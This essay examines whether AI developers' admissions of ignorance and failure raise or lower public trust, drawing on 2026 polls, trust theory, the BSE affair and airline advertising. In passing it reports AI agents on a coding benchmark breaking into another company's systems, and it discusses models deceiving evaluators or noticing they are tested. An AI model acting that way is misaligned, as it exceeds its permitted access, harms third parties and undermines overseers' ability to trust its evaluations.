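# How admitting uncertainty and failure affects trust in AI developers

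## What AI developers admit, and when trust in them is warranted

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop large AI models and ask the public to rely on them. The heads of some of these companies say they do not fully understand what they have made, and in 2026 several developers disclosed serious failures of their models. An admission here means a developer's public statement that it does not know something important about its models, or that something went wrong. Admissions could build trust by suggesting that the developer tells the truth even when it is awkward, or destroy trust by revealing how incomplete the developer's control over its models is. Whether people should trust a developer more or less after an admission is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much trust the developer deserved before it.

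In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for more research into how AI models work. He wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be, because such ignorance has almost no precedent in the history of technology. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a broader remark on 1 September 2026, two days before his company released GPT-6 Astra. "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this," he wrote in a post quoted in *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei was describing a technical gap that research might close, whereas Altman was talking about AI's effects on the world, which can't be settled by studying the inside of a model.

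The technical gap comes from how developers make these systems. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. Engineers don't write a language model's behaviour this way. They choose an architecture, data and a training algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs are good. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species, soil and trellis but doesn't design the exact shape. The developer can run the finished model but cannot say precisely why the model produced one word rather than another, or why a usually accurate model made a particular mistake.

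Interpretability research tries to read those numbers. Early work looked for single artificial neurons that stood for recognisable things, such as a car or a wheel. Most neurons in language models turned out to respond to many unrelated concepts, because a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by mixing them together. Researchers then used a mathematical technique called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons that correspond to more distinct concepts, which they call features. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more, so Anthropic had found perhaps 3% of them. Researchers have also traced some of the steps that link features. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, which leads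 to the answer, Austin. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, though Amodei himself bet on having a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

### Three kinds of admission

In his statement, Amodei admits ignorance about how models work. Developers also admit to limits in their tests and to past failures. People should distinguish between these admissions, which they tend to conflate, because each gives the public a different kind of information.

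Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic cannot explain how its models work, but this is true of the whole field. The only difference between Anthropic and its rivals that readers learn from this admission is that Anthropic's chief executive made it.

Admitting that tests are unreliable casts doubt on more of what a particular developer says. Developers test a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does. Amodei concedes in a footnote that this is unreliable for detecting deceit, and compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests whether models stick to their intended goals, wrote in September 2026 that such auditing "is starting to get really hard". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the same week that the thoughts of AI models would keep getting harder to monitor (Mills,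 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and known limits. If the tests are weak, every reassuring result in that document deserves less weight, even if the developer reported it honestly.

When a developer admits a specific failure, outsiders can compare its account with logs and often with what a victim saw. One such failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a chief executive's statement that nobody understands the technology.

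People can also trust an AI product, its developer and the wider industry to different degrees. Someone may trust ChatGPT with a spreadsheet formula, doubt that OpenAI would promptly report a flaw in it, and still think better of OpenAI than of the AI industry as a whole. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults that measured some of these attitudes separately. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.99 for large language models, 3.42 for companies and 3.09 for governments. Those averages are now old, and the more lasting finding is the correlation of 0.67 between trust in AI technologies and trust in the companies behind them. This link is strong but leaves more than half of the variation in one unexplained by the other, so an admission could plausibly lower trust in models while raising trust in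 the firm that made the admission. The survey cannot separate trust in a single developer from trust in its industry, because its measure of industry trust mixes questions about companies in general with questions about the creators of particular models.

### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone's word or conduct at some risk to oneself. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), a widely used account by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, similarly defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor them. In this account, people judge the other party on ability, benevolence and integrity. Trustworthiness is actually having the competence, good will and honesty that would justify relying on someone. When a developer admits "We do not understand our models", it gives people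 a reason to doubt its ability but may also give them evidence of its integrity, so we can't predict from the definition alone whether trust will rise or fall.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) stress in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people can trust an AI model that isn't trustworthy, and can fail to trust one that is. A person always trusts a model to do something in particular, which they call a contract. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can fulfil it, and a person's trust is warranted if it is caused by the model's trustworthiness. They propose testing this by changing how trustworthy the model is and seeing whether trust changes as well. If a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface, making its predictions worse would not reduce that trust, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good. Trust based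 on the model's record, however, will fall as the record gets worse. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want people to have warranted distrust of a model that cannot fulfil its contract.

Their account is about a person's trust in a model, but it also applies fairly well to trust in a developer. The contract is then something like "what we tell you about the safety of our models is true". Public trust in Anthropic is warranted if it would fall were Anthropic to become less honest or less competent, and unwarranted if it comes from the well-judged tone of an essay.

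Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from following a model's actual reasoning and finding it sound. Amodei's admission means that this source is mostly out of reach, even for Anthropic's own staff. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, and it requires a trustworthy evaluation as well as a trustworthy model. Few members of the public can evaluate a frontier model themselves, so they rely on reports from experts, many of whom work for the developer. Their trust in the model therefore depends heavily on their trust in the company. Admitting that the evaluations are weak undermines extrinsic trust, which is the main kind still available.

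Jacovi and colleagues hold that a person can trust a model only if they see some risk in relying on it, because trust involves being vulnerable. A developer's admission of uncertainty or failure may therefore make trust in this sense possible for someone who had never thought a chatbot could do harm.

The causal test doesn't address how much the public should trust a developer, which also matters. Warranted trust should exist because the developer is trustworthy, and it should match how trustworthy the developer is. Suppose a developer's safety claims hold 70% of the time, but the public relies on them as if they held 90% of the time. The public then trusts the developer 20 points too much. An admission that lowers the public's estimate to 72% reduces trust by 18 points but makes it more accurate, because the estimate is now within two points of the true rate. An admission that lowers the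 estimate to 40% makes the public trust the developer 30 points too little. That error is larger than the original one, and people will ignore many sound claims.

How much harm excessive distrust does depends on the stakes. Suppose a person gains one unit by acting on a true claim and loses four by acting on a false one. Relying on the developer is then worthwhile only if more than 80% of its claims are true. If the true rate is 70%, people who rely on the claims lose half a unit on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5). The person who believes the rate is 90% relies on them and takes that loss, while the people who believe it is 72% and 40% stay away and avoid it. If a false claim loses only one unit, the threshold drops to 50%, and relying on the developer gains 0.4 units on average. The person at 72% now relies on the claims and gets that gain, but the person at 40% still stays away and misses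 it. On these numbers, excessive distrust does the most harm in everyday uses of AI and the least where a wrong claim could be disastrous.

In real cases there is no equivalent of the 70% figure, because nobody has counted how often a given developer's safety claims hold. Without it, we can't tell whether a fall in trust is a correction or a mistake. Trust can also match a developer's record by luck. If the same admission would have moved the public to 72% whatever the developer's real record, their trust is unwarranted by the causal test, even though it is close to the right level.

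### Where public trust stood in 2026

Polls measure how much people trust, but not whether that trust is warranted. Trust is low in the United States. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared surveys by five pollsters that recruited respondents at random, and in every one more people viewed AI negatively than positively. Most such questions concern AI in general, but Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asks about confidence in the companies. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers trust in the information that AI produces, and AI Directory (2026) gives the full breakdown. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, presents figures from the polling company Morning Consult.

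| Pollster and dates (2026) | US adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 | How much confidence people have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% not too much or none |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 | How often people can trust AI-generated information | 76% hardly ever or only some of the time; 21% most or almost all of the time |
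| Gallup and Bentley University, 4–11 May, in Roser | 3,270 | Overall view of AI, with a middle answer on offer | 9% positive |
| Morning Consult, 6 May, in Laughlin | 1,048 | "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" | 36% not at all; 27% a little |
| Pew, 22–28 June, in Roser | 3,488 | Whether more AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | 52% more concerned; 9% more excited |

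Pew's question on companies comes closest to measuring trust in developers. In Pew Research Center (2026), 2% of Americans had a great deal of confidence, 6% had quite a bit, and 25% had some. The share with little or none was 59%, the same as in August 2024, because opposite shifts in the two parties offset each other. Counting those who lean toward each party, the share with little or no confidence fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Over the same period, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, so people relied on the products more without gaining overall confidence in the companies that make them.

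Morning Consult asked more directly about candour in its May survey, which recorded how many people agreed with various statements about US AI companies. Only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and 12% that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. These numbers are less bad than they sound, because even the most popular favourable statement, about easier access to information, drew only 31%. The unfavourable counterparts of the first two statements were more popular, with 33% agreeing that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk and 28% that untrustworthy people run them. But more than half of respondents agreed neither that AI companies are upfront nor that they play down risks, which suggests that many Americans have yet to form a view of how candid these companies are.

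In March and April, 73% of Americans had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, and 44% had none on OpenAI. Among people with an opinion, those who trusted a brand to do the right thing outnumbered those who did not by about 12 points, averaged over ten AI brands. But when the same pollster asked whether "AI companies" could be trusted to use AI responsibly, distrust led by 14 points. In August, Common Dreams (2026) reported a CNBC poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Altman, Amodei or five other technology executives to expand the use of AI responsibly.

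None of these polls can show what caused its figures, and several are easy to misread. In September 2026, after a summer of disclosed incidents, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. In Morning Consult's May survey, only 20% had agreed that there is a real risk of AI companies' products ending human civilisation. The incidents might explain part of the gap, but the wording could explain all of it, since being "somewhat concerned" about a possibility is a much weaker position than asserting that the risk is real.

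Other figures from the same months, however, show no sign of a collapse in public opinion after the summer. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in the first days of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. In Pew's February survey, 63% thought AI was developing too fast, and Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% in an October AP-NORC poll. Pew and AP-NORC used different samples, so comparing their results is a poor way to measure change over time.

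Distrust of AI developers may have causes other than their admissions. Laughlin notes that trust in AI brands began to fall after October 2025, during a wave of headlines about layoffs, deepfakes and chatbot users' mental health. Amodei, in an August 2026 post, blamed a "crisis of trust" in companies and governments that goes back decades. Differences between countries also suggest that admissions do not determine the general level of trust. Net trust in ChatGPT, the share who trust it minus the share who do not, was 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India, against 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada, although OpenAI's leaders made the same statements to all four. Perhaps few people in Nigeria or India had heard those statements, and the polls do not record who had. To isolate the effect of an admission, researchers have to choose at random who reads it.

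## The argument that candour builds trust

People who favour candour make two separate arguments. One is that the public needs it to judge an institution well, which would hold even if candour reduced trust in the institution. The other is that candour serves the institution itself, because an institution that hides bad news loses more trust once the news comes out.

### Well-placed trust

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) wants people to place trust "with good judgement" rather than simply trust more, and sometimes that means refusing trust. People wouldn't need trust if they had proofs or guarantees. They usually have neither, so they need to know what someone is claiming and who that person is, and they need a way to judge both. Well-placed trust in this sense is close to warranted trust, so an admission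 can help people place trust well even when it lowers their trust.

O'Neill rejects the idea that institutions should therefore publish as much as they can. When she spoke, British schools, hospitals and government departments were publishing more than ever, yet people reported trusting them less. She thinks deception damages trust but secrecy often doesn't, since people trust relatives and doctors without knowing everything about them. Publication can even encourage deception. Employers who know a reference will become public may write something bland and evasive, and an AI company's engineers could do the same if they know the public will read their risk assessment.

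O'Neill wants information that people can trace to a particular source and check, ideally by questioning that source. Finding the same claim in several newspapers does not verify it, because they may have copied it from one another. By this standard, the "radical transparency" that Hugging Face's chief executive called for in 2026 would help only if outsiders could test what the companies released.

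O'Neill is also sceptical of polls that show a collapse of trust. People can tell a pollster that they distrust the water company without changing what they do, but those who really distrust tap water boil it or buy bottles. On this view, Americans' growing use of chatbots is better evidence of whether they trust AI companies than their stated lack of confidence. But she concedes that behaviour is poor evidence of trust when people cannot opt out. An employee whose firm requires a chatbot is in roughly that position. Using a chatbot to draft an email also shows very little about whether someone believes its developer's safety claims, so polls are still useful for that question.

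### Openness that people can use

One objection to candour is that it can flood people with information they cannot judge. A system card can run to more than a hundred pages, and few chatbot users could evaluate the tests in it. O'Neill makes the same objection to transparency in general, arguing that a mass of information adds to confusion unless somebody sorts and assesses it, and that this only helps if people already trust whoever does it.

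The best-known attempt to solve this problem is *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report on research data by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. O'Neill was in the working group that produced it. The report calls for "intelligent openness", which has four conditions. Data must be accessible, so that people can readily find them, and intelligible to those who want to scrutinise them. They must also be assessable, so that people can judge the data's reliability and their creators' competence, and usable by others. In 2013, science ministers from the G8 countries named much the same conditions but listed being discoverable separately (Royal Society, 2014).

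The conditions apply fairly easily to a system card. Suppose a developer reports that its model deceived users in 2% of test runs. The figure is accessible if the developer puts it where anyone can find it. It is intelligible if the developer explains what it counted as deception and how many runs there were. To assess it, outsiders would need to see transcripts, learn how the developer chose the tests, and know whether the model could detect that it was being tested. Others can use the result if they have enough detail to run the same tests on another model. A developer that publishes only the figure has been open, but has given people almost no way to judge whether the figure is sound.

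Collins (2012), a member of the working group, wrote in *An intelligently open enterprise* that large-scale disclosure usually fails to meet these conditions, and that preparing data properly costs between 1% and 10% of research funding. Boulton (2013), who chaired the group, stressed that openness must also suit its audience. The Royal Society thought making data usable for the general public takes far more effort than making them available to specialists, and recommended concentrating on the data that matter most to the public.

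Even then, most people will not be able to follow the evidence. The Royal Society accepted this, and pointed out that even an immunologist probably knows little about cosmology. Citizens mostly have to rely on their own judgement of scientists' practices and standards, including whether experts argue openly with one another. O'Neill proposes a similar approach, "intelligent accountability", in which institutions should account for their successes and failures to independent people who have the time and experience to assess the evidence and who report what they find.

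This answers the flood objection only where such people exist and the public trusts them. In AI, even outside experts depend on developers for access to their models. The Royal Society also accepted that secrecy can be legitimate to protect commercial value, privacy, safety and security. An AI company could reasonably withhold exactly how its model broke into a computer system, since attackers might copy the method. But it could give the same reason for withholding something merely embarrassing. The public couldn't tell the difference, though an independent examiner who saw the full record could.

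### The argument from discovery

The second argument appeals to self-interest. Anne Marthe van der Bles led research at Cambridge on how to report uncertain numbers. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, she warned that news reports often present very uncertain estimates as absolutes, which may produce "negative sentiment if people end up feeling misled". The same reasoning applies to a company with something to hide, and a simple calculation with invented numbers makes it more precise.

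Suppose a developer discovers that one of its safety tests doesn't work, and that admitting this would lower public trust in it by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Hiding the fault would not lower trust if nobody found out, but would lower it by 30 points if somebody did, because people would learn both that the test was faulty and that the developer had hidden this, and would start to doubt its other assurances. On average, the developer then loses less trust by admitting the fault whenever the chance of discovery is greater than one in six, since a sixth of 30 points is 5. It does better to keep quiet if the chance is 10%, because the average loss from hiding the fault is then only 3 points, but candour is much the better choice if the chance is 40%, because that loss rises to 12 points.

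In general, a developer does better to admit a fault when the chance of exposure is greater than the loss from admitting it divided by the loss from being exposed. The argument is therefore strong where secrets are hard to keep and where the public punishes a cover-up much more than the original fault. It fails when the chance of exposure is below that threshold.

The calculation leaves out time. If the chance of discovery is 5% a year, it reaches about 40% over ten years, well above the threshold, but just under 10% over two years. An executive who expects to leave within two years, or a company that is about to raise money, therefore does better by hiding the fault. Someone who cares about the distant future only half as much as the present would count the 30-point loss as 15, which raises the threshold to one in three.

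It also leaves out other companies. If four rivals each lose 10 points when one developer's cover-up is exposed, the industry loses 70 points, including the developer's own 30, and candour is better for the industry whenever the chance of discovery exceeds one in fourteen. A developer whose chance of being caught is between one in fourteen and one in six gains by concealing but harms its rivals. But admissions can harm rivals too. When a chief executive says that nobody in the field understands these models, all five companies might lose 5 points. The industry would then lose 25 points from candour and do better with concealment unless the chance of discovery is above about 36%.

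Audiences also forget, but this makes no difference if they forget admissions and cover-ups equally quickly, because the ratio between the two losses stays the same. If people soon got over the cover-up, so that the developer lost the equivalent of 10 points instead of 30, while still losing 5 for the admission, concealment would be the better choice whenever the chance of discovery was below one in two. If they remembered the cover-up for longer than the admission, that threshold would fall below one in six.

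Finally, the calculation counts only trust in the developer. A fault that nobody discovers does the developer no harm, but the public goes on relying on a test that doesn't work. O'Neill's argument does not depend on the odds of getting caught. She thinks deceivers fail to treat other people as moral equals, because they exempt themselves from obligations they expect others to keep.

### British beef

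The British government's handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease", is a standard example of reassurance that went wrong. Vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. It spread through feed made from the remains of other cattle. In 1989 a committee of scientists told the government that the disease was most unlikely to affect people, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers banned the riskiest offal from human food that year, but in public the government stressed the reassurance much more than the warning. In May 1990 the chief medical officer declared that everyone could eat British beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

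On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. By the time an official inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in October 2000, 77 people had died of the human form of the disease and seven more were known to have it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*.

The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) cleared the government of lying, although the case is often remembered as a cover-up. Officials believed that the risk to humans was remote, and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry nevertheless called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the truth came out, "the public felt that they had been betrayed", and people lost confidence in what the government told them about risk.

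This outcome supports the argument from discovery, with a complication. For the officials, the equivalent of discovery was their own belief turning out to be wrong, because they weren't hiding a danger they knew to be real. They thought this was very unlikely. If they had put the chance below one in six, the illustrative numbers above would have led them to conclude that reassurance was the better policy. The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, and people who are overconfident about a risk will also underestimate the chance that events will expose them.

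The government failed to provide calibrated disclosure, which conveys what an institution knows and does not know, at the confidence its evidence supports, whether or not this helps the institution. This failure did harm beyond the loss of trust. The BSE Inquiry found that the government had not told even the people enforcing the precautions about the possible danger to humans, and that the widespread belief in beef's safety had made officials less rigorous in carrying the precautions out. If an AI developer plays down a risk in public, its own staff could likewise take the safeguards less seriously.

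British institutions concluded from the inquiry that they should be more open. In a statement carried by Just Food, a food industry news site, the new Food Standards Agency said that secrecy and a reluctance to trust the public had hampered efforts to tackle BSE. It pledged that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so". The government's formal response devoted a chapter to openness, risk and uncertainty (Hansard, 2001).

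Whether candour would have preserved more trust is harder to establish, because we can't observe how the public would have responded to franker ministers in the 1990s. The damage may also have been less lasting than the inquiry's language suggests. In a statement on the inquiry, carried by Just Food, the National Farmers' Union said that people were already eating more beef than before 1996. The union had an interest in saying so, and it credited the recovery to reforms such as a database that tracks every cow. Shoppers who trusted the new controls might still have disbelieved a minister who next told them something was safe. Researchers have since run experiments on whether candour preserves trust, using vaccine announcements that later evidence contradicted and frank accounts of vaccines' drawbacks.

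### Honesty without competence

A developer can be entirely honest about its models and still be bad at controlling them. O'Neill herself separates honesty from competence. A passer-by who sincerely gives a stranger the wrong directions isn't deceiving anyone, and neither is someone who honestly takes on a task beyond their competence. Their sincerity matters when we judge their character, but the stranger still gets lost. Someone deciding whether to let an AI model run their company's computers needs its developer to be both honest and competent.

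Defenders of candour can accept much of this. If a developer honestly reports that it can't control its models, people should believe the report and decline to rely on the models, and their trust is then well placed. But defenders can also reply that a good disclosure is evidence about competence, which is why the Royal Society said that outsiders should be able to assess, among other things, the competence of those who created the data. Suppose two developers each report that a model broke into another company's systems. One says that the model behaved unexpectedly and expresses regret. The other gives the time at which its staff noticed, names the safeguard that failed, and explains how it tested the repair. Both may be equally honest, but only the second has told outsiders enough to judge whether it is competent.

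Those details might show that the staff noticed the problem late and tested the fix badly, in which case trust should fall. A competent developer therefore has more to gain from detailed disclosure than an incompetent one, which has reason to admit failures only in general terms.

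## The argument that candour costs trust

Detailed disclosure helps a competent developer only if the public interprets it correctly, and critics of candour doubt that it will. They think frank talk about risk and failure can lower trust even in an institution that deserves it. Some object on marketing grounds that a company which keeps talking about danger becomes associated with it. Others make the philosophical argument that openness misleads people who have a false picture of how experts work.

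### Airlines and the word "safe"

In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, an August article in Fortune, Gioino (2026) accuses Amodei of a mistake that airlines learned to avoid. Gioino argues that presenting Anthropic as the AI company most committed to safety implies that AI in general is unsafe, and that the public then thinks the same of Anthropic. Airlines, on this account, moved safety out of their advertisements and into the compulsory briefing before take-off. Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp's finding that by the 1930s they had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijacking and bombing threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed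 Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. According to Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, the whole industry gave up the word "safe" for good because of the bombing.

Talking about safety could reduce trust in two ways. The first is that a reassurance about crashes reminds people of crashes. Gioino takes this idea from the linguist George Lakoff, who pointed out that people told not to think of an elephant have to picture one first. The second is that people may infer that the company has a reason to raise the subject. *Why safety isn’t safe*, an essay on airline advertising from Fly the Branded Skies, gives the example of a shopper who sees the label "natural cheese" and starts to wonder about unnatural cheese, because the maker would hardly mention it without a reason. Being reminded of a crash tells a passenger nothing new about the airline, so it doesn't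 justify a loss of trust, but a company's choice to talk about safety may be evidence that it has a problem.

The history is more complicated than the lesson Gioino draws from it. Popp's article, *Commercial pacification*, describes how American advertisers treated fear of flying as a marketing problem that careful campaigns could solve. They believed that the fear was feminine and a sign of an underdeveloped psyche. This supports the general claim that the industry managed fear on purpose, but the article concentrates on the 1920s to the 1970s, so it isn't evidence of what airlines did after Lockerbie. Airlines also didn't always avoid the subject of safety. According to *Fly the Branded Skies*, they openly advertised their safety records in the 1930s and 1940s. In the 1990s, after Lockerbie, the discount carrier Kiwi boasted of a "perfect safety record", and USAir advertised new safety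 measures following a string of crashes. Airlines did come to prefer indirect signals of safety, such as a picture of a pilot or the word "experience".

A quarrel from the late 1930s is better evidence for Gioino's point. American Airlines advertised a "low-level" route to California, and the president of United Air Lines took this as a hint that flying with United was more dangerous and bought an advertisement to dispute it. Time's *Transport Low Level* explained that airlines normally avoided such comparisons because a customer who hears that one airline's route is risky may take a train instead of choosing another airline. If Anthropic suggests that its rivals are reckless, people who don't need a chatbot can similarly avoid all chatbots, including Anthropic's.

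Airlines came closest to an admission in 1967, when Pacific Air Lines hired the comedian Stan Freberg to write a campaign that told readers most people are "scared witless of flying" and that the pilot wonders at every take-off "if this is it". The airline's chief executive defended the campaign to Time as "basically honest". Within days, the vice president of marketing and the director of advertising had lost their jobs over it. Pacific soon merged with two other carriers, but according to Fly the Branded Skies, advertising had little to do with that. The episode shows that the campaign embarrassed the company, but not that passengers trusted the airline less. The campaign also gave passengers no information about Pacific's planes or maintenance that could have helped them decide whether to fly.

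Crashes discouraged people from flying, regardless of how airlines advertised. After five crashes in the American West within two months in the 1930s, traffic on United's Pacific coast route temporarily fell by half, and fewer people flew nationwide, according to Time's *Transport Airwomen*. If AI is similar, an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in will reduce trust however the developer talks about risk. An airline that keeps the word "safe" out of its advertisements must still report its accidents to investigators. The airline comparison therefore gives AI companies a reason to be careful about using danger in marketing, but a much weaker reason to withhold a failed test.

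### The "hard questions" advertisement

Gioino's main example from AI is a television advertisement that Anthropic ran in July 2026, "There's hope in hard questions". It opened on a burning house, then showed a crowd under facial recognition, a person asleep on a city street and rows of tombstones. Voices asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?", and *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they also asked who would apply the brakes if necessary. Altman wrote that he had thought the advertisement was satire. In Gioino's reading, ordinary viewers came away thinking that every AI company, Anthropic included, was bringing about a dystopia, rather than that Anthropic was uniquely willing to face AI's risks.

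That may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and Сизов noted that many of the other sceptics seemed to work in technology. Reactions also differed, as the headline of Nield (2026) shows: *Either 'profoundly beautiful' or 'dystopian marketing slop'*. Posts on social media can't show what a typical viewer concluded. The advertisement also disclosed no fact about Anthropic's models, so its reception is better evidence of how people respond to general warnings than of how they respond to a specific admission.

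### Who frightened the public

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, similarly complained on a podcast in March 2026 that the heads of AI companies were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public," Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported. The remarks behind his complaint included Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out large numbers of white-collar jobs and his statement that he couldn't rule out consciousness in Anthropic's model, Claude. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, had predicted that AI would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated voters. Only the remark about consciousness is an admission of ignorance about a model. The others are forecasts, which could frighten people even if developers understood their models perfectly.

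Amodei answered this kind of criticism in a long post on 15 August. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings were the main cause, blaming a decades-old crisis of trust instead. He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought that advertisements promising that AI will cure cancer would not help, because most people find the promise deceptive, but that "actually curing cancer" would. Until then he intended to be honest about risks, which he claimed is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring them for public trust (quoted in Ma, 2026).

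Neither side has tested its claim about causes. The critics can point to frightening statements and to polls in which Americans dislike AI, but the two could coincide for many reasons. Amodei can point to distrust that is older than his company. That might explain why trust in AI companies is low, but it doesn't easily explain recent changes, such as the drop in trust in businesses' use of AI after two years of gains, which Gioino cites from Gallup. The warnings don't easily explain that drop either, because Amodei had been making them for years, according to VandeHei and Allen, and so presumably while trust was rising. Researchers could test for a causal effect by showing the "hard questions" advertisement to a random half of a sample and an ordinary one to the rest, then asking everyone how much they trust Anthropic and the industry.

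Amodei's proposed remedy also has a limit. If AI cured a cancer, people would have good reason to think the technology is useful and its makers are capable. But they would have little more reason to believe a company's report that its latest model is safe, because a firm can make an excellent drug and still mislead people about a different product.

### When openness misleads

In 2018 the philosopher Stephen John argued in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that openness can destroy warranted trust. This is more troubling than the marketing argument, which concerns how much trust an institution gets. John denied that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent.

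John starts with how people learn from experts they can't check. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out the two premises he thinks they rely on:

- The sociological premise is that scientific institutions work well enough that, when scientists make a claim, the best explanation is that the claim meets scientific standards.
- The epistemological premise is that if a claim meets those standards, I should accept it too.

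People can doubt that a claim meets its field's standards, or they can reject the standards themselves. Climate sceptics usually accept scientific standards but think that money or politics explains what climate scientists say. An astrologer's forecast may meet the standards of astrology, but most people don't accept those standards.

John argues that many people judge the sociological premise by a false picture of science. They expect certainty and open-mindedness, but good science involves plenty of doubt and some stubbornness, because a new theory often needs defenders before the evidence for it is in. In 2009 somebody hacked and published thousands of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. One email mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline", and some readers thought they had found a conspiracy. Several inquiries found no wrongdoing. Some people had seen more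 of how climate science works and ended up with less accurate beliefs about it.

John applies the same reasoning to uncertainty. Politicians and the public may take an honest "we're not sure" as a sign of incompetence or an excuse to do nothing. He therefore thinks scientists may sometimes "well-lead" people, which means saying something that isn't strictly true to bring them to a true belief. His example is a shepherd who sees one wolf but cries that a pack is attacking, because only a pack will make the villagers come. Although the villagers are wrong about the number of wolves, they correctly believe that the sheep are in danger. Economists may do something similar. Dani Rodrik, an economist, says his colleagues argue in seminars about the effects of trade agreements but leave out their doubts in public to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians".

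John still treats honesty as the default. His one firm rule is against "wishful speaking", which means making poorly established claims for a purpose other than the truth, such as profit.

The philosopher Byron Hyde raises a similar problem in *Lying increases trust in science* (2025). Transparency about science, medicine and government can reduce trust, even though trust in science is supposed to require it. Hyde argues that people idealise science, so good news about it raises their trust, while bad news, such as a failed experiment or a conflict of interest, lowers it. If trust were all that mattered, institutions should make sure they had only good news to report, which might mean lying. Hyde sees this conclusion as a problem and would prefer to teach people that science is fallible. Despite its title, the paper is a philosophical argument, and experiments are needed to measure how much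 bad news reduces trust.

### From climate scientists to AI companies

Climate science suits John's argument because many research groups work on the same questions and can build a reputation by finding one another's mistakes. An AI developer builds a model, chooses most of the tests, decides which results to publish and earns more if those results are reassuring. When it says that its model poses little risk, it may be saying so because of the evidence or because it wants to sell the model, so the public can't take the sociological premise for granted. The epistemological premise is also doubtful. The field has no settled standard for showing that a model is safe, and developers themselves say that their tests are becoming less reliable, so a claim might meet a company's standards and still not deserve acceptance.

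Well-leading also requires the speaker to know the truth, as the shepherd who has seen the wolf does. A developer that doesn't know whether its model will deceive people can't know which belief to lead them to. British officials sincerely thought they were leading the public to a true belief about beef, but they were wrong.

In *Scientific deceit*, John (2018) develops the idea of wishful speaking using the example of "ghost-managed" pharmaceutical research, in which drug companies shape studies from behind the scenes. An AI company that calls a poorly tested model safe in order to sell it is doing much the same thing. Even on John's view, then, a developer is not justified in overstating what its tests show.

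Hyde's argument depends on people idealising the institution. Few Americans idealise AI companies, since only about one in eight think they are upfront about risks. An admission might reduce trust in an AI company less than it would reduce trust in a respected doctor, because fewer people expected better. Hyde's remedy is also riskier when a company uses it. Scientists who teach the public that experiments often fail are correcting a mistake, whereas a developer that teaches the public to expect its models to break into other firms' computers would be lowering the standard by which people judge it.

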